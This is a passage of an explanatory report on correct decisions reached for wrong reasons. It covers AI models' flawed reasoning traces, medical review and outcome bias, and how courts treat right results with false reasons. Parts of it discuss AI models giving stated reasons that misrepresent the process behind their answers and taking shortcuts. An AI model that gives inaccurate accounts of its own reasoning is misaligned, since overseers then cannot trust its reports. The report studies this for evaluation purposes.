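| Contains an explanation | 0.932 | 0.924 |

The red herring reduced the quality of the answers and the reasoning by similar amounts, but the explanations remained coherent. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the working would have missed the errors. Each problem appeared both with and without the red herring, so differences in difficulty can't explain the drop.

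The models' own difficulty ratings were little help in predicting errors. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the problems they had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy can't fall on a problem the model never solves, and such problems were three times as common in the hardest group. Even so, a reviewer who checked only the problems a model rated hard would miss many of the failures.

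Each problem with a red herring is a sibling of the original, so this experiment is close to the test described above. Akimitsu graded the reasoning on both versions but reports only averages, which don't show whether a model that solved the original with flawed reasoning was more likely to fail on the sibling.

The averages don't show how many right answers had flawed reasoning. On the original problems, the share of right answers was 4.3 points higher than the share of correct reasoning, so at least that share of responses were right without reasoning the judge accepted. But responses with no explanation counted as incorrect reasoning and could account for the whole gap. Someone with the individual responses could exclude those and make the comparison, but a red herring isn't aimed at a particular flawed rule, so the effect might be weaker than with sibling problems built to target one.

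Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, did predict later behavior from a single trace. They trained a forecaster to estimate how often a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, would repeat its answer, and which parts of the question would change the answer if someone removed them. They measured how well it ranked the cases, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking:

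| Forecast | With the trace | Without the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model repeat its answer? | 0.568 | 0.316 |
| Which parts of the question matter? | 0.723 | 0.714 |

The trace clearly helped with the first forecast, but removing it made a difference of only 0.009 for the second when the rest of the input was arranged the same way. Levy and colleagues nevertheless write that removing it hurt both substantially.

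Reading the trace as ordinary prose worked much less well. For a second model, the trained forecaster scored 0.740 on repeated answers, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reading the same traces, scored 0.224 and 0.267. A trace can therefore contain information about later behavior that a reader looking for good and bad reasons won't find. But a model can repeat a wrong answer as reliably as a right one, so none of these scores measures how well a trace predicts errors. The same limit applies to Mayne and colleagues' finding that stated reasons help an observer predict a model's next decision.

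There is also evidence that an invalid trace doesn't always lead to failure. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, researchers trained some models on traces after shuffling a tenth of the words in part of the text. These models never produced a valid trace, but they were nearly as accurate as normally trained models, even on problems deeper than those in training. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems still solved 82% of familiar problems.

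This is a serious objection to treating every bad trace as a warning, but it is weaker when the stated reason is a false rule that someone could apply. Unlike a scrambled sentence, the claim that "streptococci resist penicillin" could guide a doctor's treatment of the next patient.

### Doctors' examinations and later complaints

Medicine has longer records of what happens after an assessment. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took a Canadian licensing examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practiced in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them, and 17.1% of the doctors had at least one.

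The doctors had also taken a written examination with two parts. One consisted of about 450 multiple-choice questions. The other presented 36 to 40 clinical problems and asked only about the critical decisions, where a mistake could affect the patient. The table shows how many times higher the complaint rate was for each two-standard-deviation drop in score, after adjusting for sex, specialty, country of training and province:

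| Score | All upheld complaints | Quality-of-care complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1.25 (1.03–1.50) | 1.29 (0.92–1.80) |
| Clinical decision-making | 1.51 (1.25–1.84) | 1.77 (1.25–2.56) |
| Communication with patients | 1.38 (1.18–1.62) | 1.38 (1.03–1.86) |
| Problem-solving after seeing a patient | 1.02 (0.88–1.19) | 1.01 (0.76–1.33) |

The decision-making score had the strongest association even though it was less reliable than the multiple-choice score, and low reliability usually weakens an association. The intervals overlap, so the study doesn't establish that the decision-making score predicts better. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that it did well because its questions focused on the points where doctors make harmful mistakes. If so, that supports testing AI models with siblings where a flawed rule would do damage, instead of asking more questions of every kind.

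The study also found that adding the communication score to the decision-making score improved the prediction of complaints overall, though the improvement wasn't statistically significant for complaints about quality of care. An evaluator of AI models should likewise check whether a reason score improves a prediction that already uses difficulty and confidence, since the score could be associated with errors and still add nothing to that prediction.

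These results are an encouraging precedent, but they don't show that bad reasons lead to bad decisions. The decision-making questions graded the doctors' choices, not their reasons. The problem-solving score might sound closer to a test of reasoning, but it graded short answers on diagnosis and management, and it predicted nothing. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of errors, because most of the upheld ones concerned attitude or communication, and patients don't notice or report every mistake.

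Later work has looked at quality of care more directly, and *Doctor scores on national qualifying examinations predict quality of care* reports the relationship in its title. A Medical Council of Canada (2009) report on examination scores and clinical performance describes the same 3,424 doctors as the complaints study, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. All this research compares doctors with each other. It doesn't test whether one doctor's right decisions were followed by more mistakes when the reasons for them were poor.

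### Which studies test later errors

| Study | Outcome | Same answer or other cases? | Did it link the quality of a reason to errors on other cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moëll and colleagues | Errors | Same answer | No |
| Nyandwi and colleagues | Errors | Same answer | No |
| Fedorova and colleagues | Errors | Same answer | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Errors | Siblings with new numbers | No, it didn't grade reasons |
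| Akimitsu | Errors | Siblings with a red herring | No, it graded reasons but reports only averages |
| Levy and colleagues | Repeated or changed answers | New runs and edited questions | No, it didn't measure errors |
| Tamblyn and colleagues | Complaints | Years of later practice | No, it graded doctors' answers and skills |

Until someone runs the full test, a clinic that finds a flawed reason behind a correct prescription shouldn't assign that reason a risk of later error. It can instead test whether the model acts on the reason in other cases. If the model wrote that streptococci resist penicillin, the clinic can give it twenty cases of strep in patients with no penicillin allergy and count how often it withholds amoxicillin. This takes minutes and measures the error directly. Even if flawed reasons predict later errors poorly on average, the clinic can use them to choose which cases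 to test. A general prediction would matter more where nobody can write the test cases in advance, or where there are too many flawed reasons to test one by one.

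## How clinical review treats a right decision with a wrong reason

Medicine has several established ways of reviewing doctors' decisions, but most start when a patient is harmed, so they rarely examine a right decision with a wrong reason.

A resident, a doctor in specialist training, might see a woman with a fever, a cough and shortness of breath, notice a pale area over the right lung on her chest X-ray, and diagnose pneumonia. The pale area is only breast tissue, but she does have pneumonia in her left lung, behind the heart, where it is easy to miss. The usual antibiotics work and she recovers. The same misreading could later lead the resident to give antibiotics to a patient whose breathlessness comes from a blood clot in the lung.

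### Five chances to notice the mistake

The details vary between hospitals and countries, but the main forms of review work roughly like this:

| Form of review | What usually starts it | What reviewers judge | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision and teaching | Routine contact with a senior doctor | The resident's findings, reasoning and plan | Feedback, a grade, closer supervision |
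| Morbidity and mortality conference | A death or complication | What went wrong and what colleagues can learn | Teaching points, new procedures |
| Hospital peer review | A bad outcome or complaint, sometimes a routine sample | Whether the care met the professional standard | No action, advice, monitoring, limits on practice |
| Incident report | A staff member notices an error or a near miss | How the event happened | Changes to equipment, staffing or procedures |
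| Malpractice claim | A patient or family alleges an injury | Whether substandard care caused the injury | Dismissal, settlement, damages |

Supervision is the most likely to catch the misreading, because the supervisor may look at the X-ray with the resident. But if the resident only reports "pneumonia on the X-ray", the supervisor may just check that the treatment fits. The resident could also catch the mistake when the radiologist's report places the pneumonia in the left lung. A careful resident would notice the discrepancy, but one who is busy might see the word "pneumonia" and move on.

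The morbidity and mortality conference won't discuss the woman's case, because she neither died nor had a complication. A peer reviewer might see her chart in a routine sample, but if they read only the notes, they would find a sensible diagnosis and the right drug. Someone could file an incident report, since many reporting systems accept reports of errors that harmed nobody, but they would first have to notice the error and think it worth reporting.

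A malpractice claim would fail even if every expert agreed that a competent doctor would have read the X-ray correctly. Negligence requires substandard care that caused an injury, and the woman has no injury.

Reviewers have good reasons to start with cases where a patient was harmed. Their time is limited, and injured patients need an explanation. Baron and Hershey (1988) point out in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that a bad outcome is also reasonable evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer knows little else. They add that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. But when reviews start from harm, a hospital can't use the reviewed cases to estimate how often its doctors are right for the wrong reason.

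### How the outcome changes the verdict

Even when a reviewer examines the reasoning, a good outcome can make it look better than it was. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a man of 55 had chest pain that a bypass operation would relieve. The operation would also raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions.

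Across seven such pairs, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 higher on average. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it shouldn't, but they still gave higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well. In a later experiment with gambles, people also rated a choice more highly when the rejected option would have paid less.

Twenty students is a small sample, but a larger study found the same result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating from memory. The ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Among people who said the outcome shouldn't count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations.

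Experienced doctors also judge their colleagues' care more harshly when the injury is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anesthesiologists rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. Ratings were significantly harsher for the permanent injury in 15 of the 21 pairs.

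All of those patients came to some harm, so the experiment doesn't show how reviewers treat a case that ended well. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), a US government summary, obscures this by calling the milder outcome "favorable". Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, did include good outcomes. They asked 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, to rate the care in four cases, and randomly varied what the doctors learned about the outcome. For a headache case with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. For the other three it did:

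| Share of doctors who rated the care adequate | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

When the care was good, the main effect was that doctors judged it too harshly after a bad outcome. When the care was poor, a good outcome tripled the share of doctors who found it adequate, from 8% to 24%, although the confidence intervals for those figures overlap slightly. This second effect would make reviewers more lenient toward the resident's misreading.

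The closest match to the pneumonia case comes from van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*. They showed 62 supervisors six cases in which a resident settled on one diagnosis and never considered or tested for the alternative. In one, the resident gave a breathless patient antibiotics for pneumonia without thinking of a clot in the lung. For each supervisor, the resident's diagnosis proved right in three cases and wrong in the other three. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 when the diagnosis was right and 5.25 when it was wrong. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so on average the same reasoning passed only when the diagnosis was right.

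About 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the diagnostic process rather than the outcome, so someone who read only the comments would have thought the supervisors were grading the reasoning alone.

Knowing the outcome also affects which faults reviewers find. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and identify cognitive biases from a list. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases per case when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. They also disagreed about which biases were present, so such labels are a poor basis for judging a colleague.

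### How medical schools grade reasons

Examiners can grade reasoning without waiting for harm, because they choose the cases. But many tests of clinical judgment still grade only the decision. Key-feature questions, like the decision-making questions in the Canadian licensing examination described earlier, ask only for the critical choices in a case, such as which test to order next, so a candidate who makes the right choice for a bad reason gets full marks.

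A written diagnostic justification lets examiners grade a student's reasoning directly. *Examining the diagnostic justification abilities of fourth-year medical students* (Williams and Klamen, 2012) covers 137 students at Southern Illinois University who examined 14 people trained to act as patients. In nine of the cases, the students also explained in writing how they had used the patient's data to narrow a list of possible diagnoses to a final one. Two physicians graded each answer, and their rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.75 for one year's class and 0.64 for the next.

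The justification score and the ordinary examination score usually led to the same pass or fail result. When they differed, most of the students would have passed the ordinary examination but failed on their justifications. The ordinary score covered the students' findings, their lists of possible diagnoses and their final diagnoses, but it could miss a serious weakness in how the students connected these.

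SIU School of Medicine's rating form, *Diagnosis Justification* (2022), scores three things from 0 to 3: the range of diagnoses considered, the use of key findings, and the thought process. It also has one box for findings the student misinterpreted and another for findings the patient didn't have. Either box could apply to the resident's X-ray, but graders fill them in only when they rate that part of the answer poor or borderline. If a student misreads one finding in an otherwise competent argument, the error could go unrecorded. A version for AI models should have graders record every misread finding, whatever the overall score.

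Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Guessing right*, measured how often students are right for the wrong reason. They gave 148 German medical students up to 15 virtual patients each and asked for a diagnosis and a justification. Of the 1,135 correct diagnoses:

- 1,042 (92%) had a correct explanation.
- 80 (7%) had an explanation with an objective error, such as a misread electrocardiogram or a false account of how the disease caused a symptom.
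- 13 (1%) were guesses.

About 30% of the 80 errors came from misinterpreting test results, so mistakes like the resident's affected roughly 2% of correct diagnoses. The 1% figure for guesses is probably too low, because Braun and colleagues counted a guess only if the student admitted to it. The rate of wrong explanations also varied between cases, and in one heart failure case only 70% of the explanations for a correct diagnosis were right. Harder cases didn't have more wrong explanations overall, whereas AI models took more shortcuts on the harder science problems.

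Braun and colleagues treat a wrong explanation as a sign of a wrong diagnostic process. They may be right, but the students wrote their explanations after reaching a diagnosis, so some may have recognized the disease correctly and then explained it badly. A model's stated reason may likewise be wrong even when the process that produced its action was sound.

Justification seems to be a separate skill that students learn late. In *Deliberate practice of diagnostic clinical reasoning reveals low performance*, 121 first- and second-year students scored 30% to 48% lower on justifying a diagnosis than on listing possibilities, ordering tests and naming the right disease. They underused evidence against the diagnoses they had rejected. Their justification scores rose by 40% after 10 or 11 practice cases with detailed feedback. These scores cover wrong diagnoses as well as right ones, so they don't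 give another estimate of Braun and colleagues' 7%.

### The R-IDEA rubric and 17 AI models

R-IDEA is a 10-point rubric for the reasoning that doctors write in patients' notes. It gives up to 4 points for an interpretive summary of the case and up to 2 each for the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the most likely one, and the discussion of alternatives. The physicians who developed it rated 252 admission notes by hospital trainees, and 53% scored at least 6, the threshold for high quality.

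Those physicians didn't have the full charts, so they scored whether a note displayed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. The resident's note could score very well by summarizing the case neatly, listing a clot as an alternative, and explaining that the X-ray shows pneumonia in the right lung. A supervisor who knows the patient would have to check the X-ray as well.

In July 2026, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues applied an adapted R-IDEA to AI models in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They wrote 20 complex blood-cancer cases in which a model had to request test results one at a time, over three rounds, and commit to a diagnosis and treatment in each round. Seventeen of the 32 models tested gave full reasoning traces, which produced 1,008 evaluations. The average score was 8.22, and 91.1% scored at least 6.

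This doesn't mean that the models reason better than the trainees. A reasoning trace can run to many paragraphs, which gives it more room to earn points than a doctor's brief note to colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 32 models tested, did the scoring, and the researchers checked a sample of 50.

The same model also checked for reasoning errors and found them in 89 of the 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). The most common errors were stopping the search after finding one plausible explanation, accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly, and sticking with a first impression. Of the 93 errors, 10 were of high severity and none was critical. Rates for individual models ranged from 1.7% to 26.7%, but each model had only about 60 evaluations, so the lowest rate comes from one flawed trace.

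The 8.8% covers every trace, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, so it is not the rate of right diagnoses with wrong reasons. Braitsch and colleagues also left missed findings and incomplete investigations off the list of errors, because other parts of the study measured them. Those problems were serious, since in the final round the models obtained only 25.7% of the available information. The list included invented findings but had no category for real findings that the model misinterpreted.

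The grader had to judge each error by the information the model had at the time, which should reduce hindsight bias. But several of the error categories are cognitive biases like those that physicians in Zwaan and colleagues' study couldn't agree on, so the counts for particular errors are doubtful.

The grader may also have missed errors. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two physicians label 305 pieces of a small model's reasoning about 40 real patients. AI judges flagged 4% to 41% of the pieces that the physicians considered problematic, depending on the model. The physicians' standard was strict, since they counted partly true or inconclusive statements as problems. Opus 4.6 also wasn't among the judges. The result still suggests that 8.8% is more likely to be too low than too high.

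Braitsch and colleagues write in their summary that reasoning scores "decorrelated" from accuracy, but their results show a moderate positive correlation of 0.56, so models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate. That correlation compares the models' averages, so a doctor can't use it to judge whether a well-argued trace about a particular patient has the right diagnosis.

### When the wrong reason comes from an AI adviser

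Suppose an AI adviser misread the woman's X-ray and reported pneumonia in the right lung, and the resident agreed and signed the note. The five forms of review would mostly treat the decision as the resident's own. They would be no more likely to examine it, because the woman recovered.

In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, advised that doctors who follow an AI recommendation should be prepared to give a rationale. Following one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. By that standard, the resident would need a better reason than "the AI said so." But a board can only review cases it learns of, and a patient who recovered has little reason to complain.

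In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, provided that the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. The exemption doesn't extend to software that analyzes medical images, so it wouldn't cover the X-ray adviser.

A doctor's signature is weak evidence that the doctor made an independent check. Braitsch and colleagues cite a finding by Wysocki and colleagues that AI explanations can make health professionals more likely to over-rely on a model and to look for confirmation. If an explanation mentions the right lung, a resident will look there and may see what the explanation described.

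It would be safer for the resident to write down a reading of the X-ray before opening the adviser's report. If the resident writes "left lung" and the adviser says "right lung", the mismatch reveals the false reason even though both say "pneumonia". The chart should then keep both readings and the adviser's recommendation. The recommendation may not follow from the adviser's own findings, as happened in some of ChatGPT Health's triage responses.

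The hospital should also treat the adviser's misreading as an incident, even though nobody was hurt. A resident who mistakes breast tissue for pneumonia endangers their own patients, but a model with the same fault can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

Reviewers can find such errors only by looking at cases that went well. Plaum and colleagues recommend evaluating all cases regardless of outcome. That would take too long in most hospitals, but a modest random sample would provide much of the benefit. If 7% of right decisions had a false explanation, as among Braun and colleagues' students, a random sample of 50 right decisions would have a 97% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.93^50). The reviewers would have to check the X-rays, because the notes alone would look fine.

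## How courts treat a right decision with a wrong reason

Courts routinely examine decisions that turned out well, which hospital reviewers seldom do. The losing party wants the decision overturned and can challenge a bad reason even when the result was correct. Whether the challenge succeeds depends on who made the decision and what purpose the reason served.

Suppose a US federal agency pays a heating benefit to people who earn under $2,000 a month and have under $5,000 in savings. A woman who earns $2,400 a month applies. The agency's language model misreads her savings of $900 as $9,000 and drafts a letter refusing the benefit because she has too much saved. An official signs it. The refusal is right, since she earns too much, but the only reason in the letter is false.

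The law treats this combination differently for different kinds of decision:

| Decision | What a court mainly examines | Does a right decision survive a wrong reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower court's judgment | Whether the result is legally correct | Usually |
| US federal agency's decision | The reasons the agency gave at the time | Usually not, but there are exceptions |
| Public body's decision in England | The legal error, then whether it probably changed the outcome | Often |
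| Arrest | The facts the officer knew | Yes, if those facts justified an arrest |
| Dismissal of an employee, challenged as discrimination | The employer's real reason | Not if the real reason was unlawful |
| Refusal of credit | Whether the applicant received the actual reasons | The refusal may stand, but the notice breaks the law |

### Judgments of lower courts

If a trial judge reaches the right result by bad reasoning, an appeal court will usually uphold the result. Suppose a judge dismisses a lawsuit because the claimant sued in the wrong county. The county was correct, but the claim was a year too late, as the defendant had also argued. The appeal court can uphold the dismissal because the claim was late.

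Florida's courts call this the tipsy coachman doctrine. The name goes back to *Lee v. Porter* (1879), in which the Georgia Supreme Court said that the human mind often "finds the truth when wholly unable to find the way that leads to it". The court then quoted the verse about the coachman from Goldsmith's poem *Retaliation* (1774), which describes a man of impulse, "His conduct still right, with his argument wrong".

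The usual justification is efficiency. If the appeal judges sent the late claim back, the trial judge would dismiss it again for the right reason, and everyone would have paid for another hearing. The appeal judges can also supply the right reason themselves, because deciding what the law requires is their job.

The doctrine has limits. The Florida Supreme Court said in *Robertson v. State* (2002) that the record must contain a basis for the substitute reason, so an appeal court can't uphold a ruling using evidence that nobody presented. It also can't decide a question that belongs to a jury. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), a printer traded shares after working out the names of takeover targets from confidential documents. The government defended his conviction on the theory that he had wronged his employer's customers. The US Supreme Court refused to consider that theory because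 the trial judge had not put it to the jury.

### Decisions of government agencies

American courts apply nearly the opposite rule to federal agencies. The rule comes from *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the reorganization of a utility company. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering the reorganization plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares for about $328,000. The final plan would have converted those shares into stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price, but it still made them give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest because it believed that courts had long forbidden people in their position to trade.

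The Supreme Court found that courts had never imposed such a ban. The SEC's lawyers then argued more convincingly that managers control the timing of a reorganization and that the SEC's experience justified a strict rule. The Court agreed that the SEC had the power to make such a rule. But the SEC hadn't relied on that argument when it issued the order, so the Court wouldn't uphold the order on that basis.

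Justice Black, one of three dissenters against a majority of four, thought this was a waste of time. He wrote that the Court was conceding that the SEC could do exactly what it had done, and was sending the case back so that the SEC could use more words. Later events partly supported his view. The SEC reconsidered, reached the same result and explained it as its own judgment about reorganizations. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld that order in an opinion by Justice Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent four years earlier.

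Appeals from an agency differ from appeals between courts because of who has the authority to decide. Appeal judges can decide for themselves whether a claim was too late, but Congress gave the SEC, not the courts, the job of deciding what was fair to investors. The SEC might have decided otherwise if it had known that no existing rule compelled its decision. The U.S. Supreme Court compared this to a missing jury finding, which appeal judges also can't supply.

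Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, adds a reason for the rule based on accountability. An agency's lawyers can invent a good argument after someone sues, but the officials who answer to the public may never have accepted it. Requiring those officials to give the reason themselves also encourages them to have one. Stack thinks the Constitution itself supports the rule, because Congress can validly give an agency power only if the agency must state its grounds for using it.

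*Chenery Unmasked* disputes this. It treats the rule as one that judges made and can change, and argues that late reasons are sometimes sensible. It also says courts have responded by "cheating" on the rule, which leaves the law more confused than it should be. Both sides have a point in the SEC's case. Sending it back produced a decision that the responsible officials had reasoned through, but the managers still lost their profit.

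The rule remains strong. In *Calcutt v. FDIC*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had banned the former head of a Michigan bank from the industry and fined him $125,000. An appeals court found that the FDIC had used the wrong test for whether he caused the bank's losses. Of the harms the FDIC had counted, the appeals court accepted a $30,000 loss and part of a $6.4 million loss, but not the bank's investigation and legal costs. It still upheld the ban and the fine because it thought the remaining evidence was enough.

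The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without a dissent. It was the FDIC's job to decide whether to punish the banker and how severely, and the agency had never considered those questions using the right test and the smaller losses.

A more recent case is closer to the heating benefit example, because the agency's stated reason was untrue. A doctor asked the Department of Health and Human Services to reconsider a report about him in a national database, and sent documents he had obtained in other lawsuits. The department replied that he was "not eligible" for another review. Under its own guidebook, such requests would receive a decision. When the doctor sued, the department's lawyers said that it had examined the documents and found nothing to justify a change.

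Judge Oldham (2026) refused to consider the department's new explanation in *John Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, writing for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The explanation may have been a good reason to turn the doctor down, but the department hadn't given it to him at the time. Judge Haynes agreed that the case should go back, but wanted the trial court to hear the doctor's arguments first, since he'd had no lawyer there.

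### When the agency wins anyway

Courts make exceptions when sending a case back couldn't change the result. The clearest exception is for decisions the law required. If an agency had to refuse an application, the refusal can stand even though the agency explained it badly. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged this exception in the banker's case but called it narrow, and it didn't apply there because no law required the FDIC to impose a ban.

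A court can also ignore a mistake that made no difference. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs review of federal agencies, requires courts to take account of whether an error was prejudicial. That requirement is in tension with the *Chenery* rule. Agencies would seldom have to reconsider anything if courts excused every error that probably didn't matter, but the requirement would have very little effect if courts excused an error only when the agency had to reach the same result anyway.

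The U.S. Supreme Court considered the conflict in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids that their plans for keeping the products away from children would be critical to their applications. It then rejected applications without reading the plans. The FDA said skipping the plans was harmless, because it had later read nearly identical plans from other companies and rejected those applications too.

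The Court declined to give a complete answer, but said the Fifth Circuit was wrong to recognize only one exception, for compelled results. A court needn't send a case back over one unsound factual finding among many if the mistake clearly had no bearing on the agency's decision. The Court didn't accept the FDA's argument outright, though, and told the Fifth Circuit to decide the point again.

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor whose work the Court cited, was pleased that it had softened the rule but found its guidance hard to use. In Notice & Comment's *A Small Step to a Better APA*, he asks whether the lower court should apply the harmless-error rule "but not too hard". He favors forgiving more mistakes because an agency would be foolish to give bad reasons in the hope that a court might excuse them. He also notes that courts excuse errors most often in immigration and disability cases, where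 the agencies' decisions are sometimes poor but the claimants' cases are often visibly weak. A court is therefore more likely to excuse a false reason given to an applicant for a benefit than one given to an e-cigarette company.

An agency can also protect itself by giving more than one reason. In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* about when a power plant or factory needs a permit for changes that affect its emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had justified the rule partly by its power to fill gaps in unclear laws, a power that courts no longer recognize in the same form. But it had also said the rule was consistent with the best reading of the Clean Air Act. The judges thought it clear that the EPA would have issued the rule for that reason alone.

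### When the only dispute is about the law

The same case raised the larger question of whether a court should send a case back when an agency has interpreted a statute correctly but reasoned badly. Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best interpretation themselves. Since judges now have to decide what the statute means anyway, it is no longer obvious why they should send a correct interpretation back for better reasoning.

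In February 2026, the D.C. Circuit came close to saying so in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. Immigrant groups had challenged the tax authority's agreement to share people's addresses with immigration officials, partly because the authority had changed its interpretation of a tax law without explanation. The groups conceded that if the court agreed with the new interpretation, asking for an explanation would be a "useless formality". The judges agreed with the interpretation and saw no reason to ask for an explanation.

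In the July case, the D.C. Circuit said there was "reason to think" that the *Chenery* rule no longer covers pure questions of interpretation, but left the question open. Michael Pepson reviews the dispute in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026). He cites a trial judge who held that the rule doesn't limit which interpretations a court may consider, and writes that this judge "reached the same conclusion" as another. The other judge had been more cautious, saying that only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, but that he had to consider whether anything was left for the agency to do.

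The argument for an exception is strong where the statute leaves the agency nothing to decide, because the agency is then like a trial judge who got the law right for a bad reason. It is weaker where the statute merely permits what the agency did, because being allowed to issue a rule doesn't mean the EPA would have chosen to. The Supreme Court also wrote in its 1943 opinion that an order resting on a legal error can't stand, which points against an exception. The Court has not yet settled the matter.

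### The English test

English courts start with a similar rule. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a council had refused to house a family because it wasn't satisfied that relatives had harassed them in Greece. After the family sued, a housing officer gave a different reason, that they could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if the harassment had happened. The Court of Appeal refused to accept the new reason.

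But since 2015, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 has required the High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the error. The court may disregard this requirement only for reasons of exceptional public interest. The judge therefore has to predict what the public body would have done, which the American appeal court was wrong to do in the banker's case.

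Suppose officials can waive the income limit for the heating benefit, and do so for 1 in 50 people with the woman's income. An American court would probably send her case back, because the agency decides who gets a waiver and might give her one. An English judge applying section 31(2A) would probably leave the refusal in place. This saves time in the 49 cases where nothing would change, but it also denies the benefit to the one person who would have received a waiver. The false reason makes that person harder to identify, because nobody looked at the facts that might have justified a waiver.

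Most English benefit claimants would never need this test, since they can appeal to a tribunal that decides the claim afresh.

### Arrests and other decisions judged by the facts

For some decisions, the stated reason hardly matters. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Devenpeck v. Alford* (2004), police in Washington State stopped Jerome Alford because they suspected him of impersonating an officer. His car had flashing headlights, he had handcuffs and a police scanner, and he gave evasive answers. The officers then noticed that he was recording them and arrested him for that. Recording the police at a traffic stop was legal in the state, and Alford told them so, adding that he had a copy of the court decision in his glove compartment.

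A lower court held the arrest unlawful because impersonating an officer wasn't "closely related" to the offense the police had named. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that an arrest is lawful if the facts known to the officer give probable cause to believe that the person committed a crime, even if the officer names a different one. The justices left it to the lower court to decide whether the police had probable cause to arrest Alford for impersonation or obstruction.

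The Court worried that under a stricter rule, the same facts would justify an arrest by an experienced officer but not by a beginner who named the wrong law. It also predicted that officers would respond by giving no reason or by listing every offense they could think of. That objection is weaker for an agency that must give reasons, because it can't stay silent. The agency could still instruct its model to list every possible ground for refusal, and an applicant given ten grounds would have trouble telling which one mattered.

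This approach avoids outcome bias because courts consider only the facts the officer knew at the time. If the police arrest someone on a hunch and then find stolen goods, the discovery doesn't make the arrest lawful.

### When the real reason decides the case

A decision can have a good justification and still be unlawful because of the actual reason for it. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), a newspaper company dismissed a 62-year-old secretary, who sued for age discrimination. The company then learned that she had copied confidential papers, and said it would have dismissed her for that. The US Supreme Court held that she could still sue, because the company couldn't have dismissed her for something it didn't know about. But employees in her position generally couldn't get their jobs back, and any back pay would normally stop at the date the employer learned of the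 misconduct.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against race and sex discrimination at work, makes a similar compromise for mixed motives. An employer breaks the law if race was one motivating factor in a dismissal, even if there were others. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it has still broken the law, but the employee can't recover damages or return to the job. The employee can still obtain a court declaration and legal fees.

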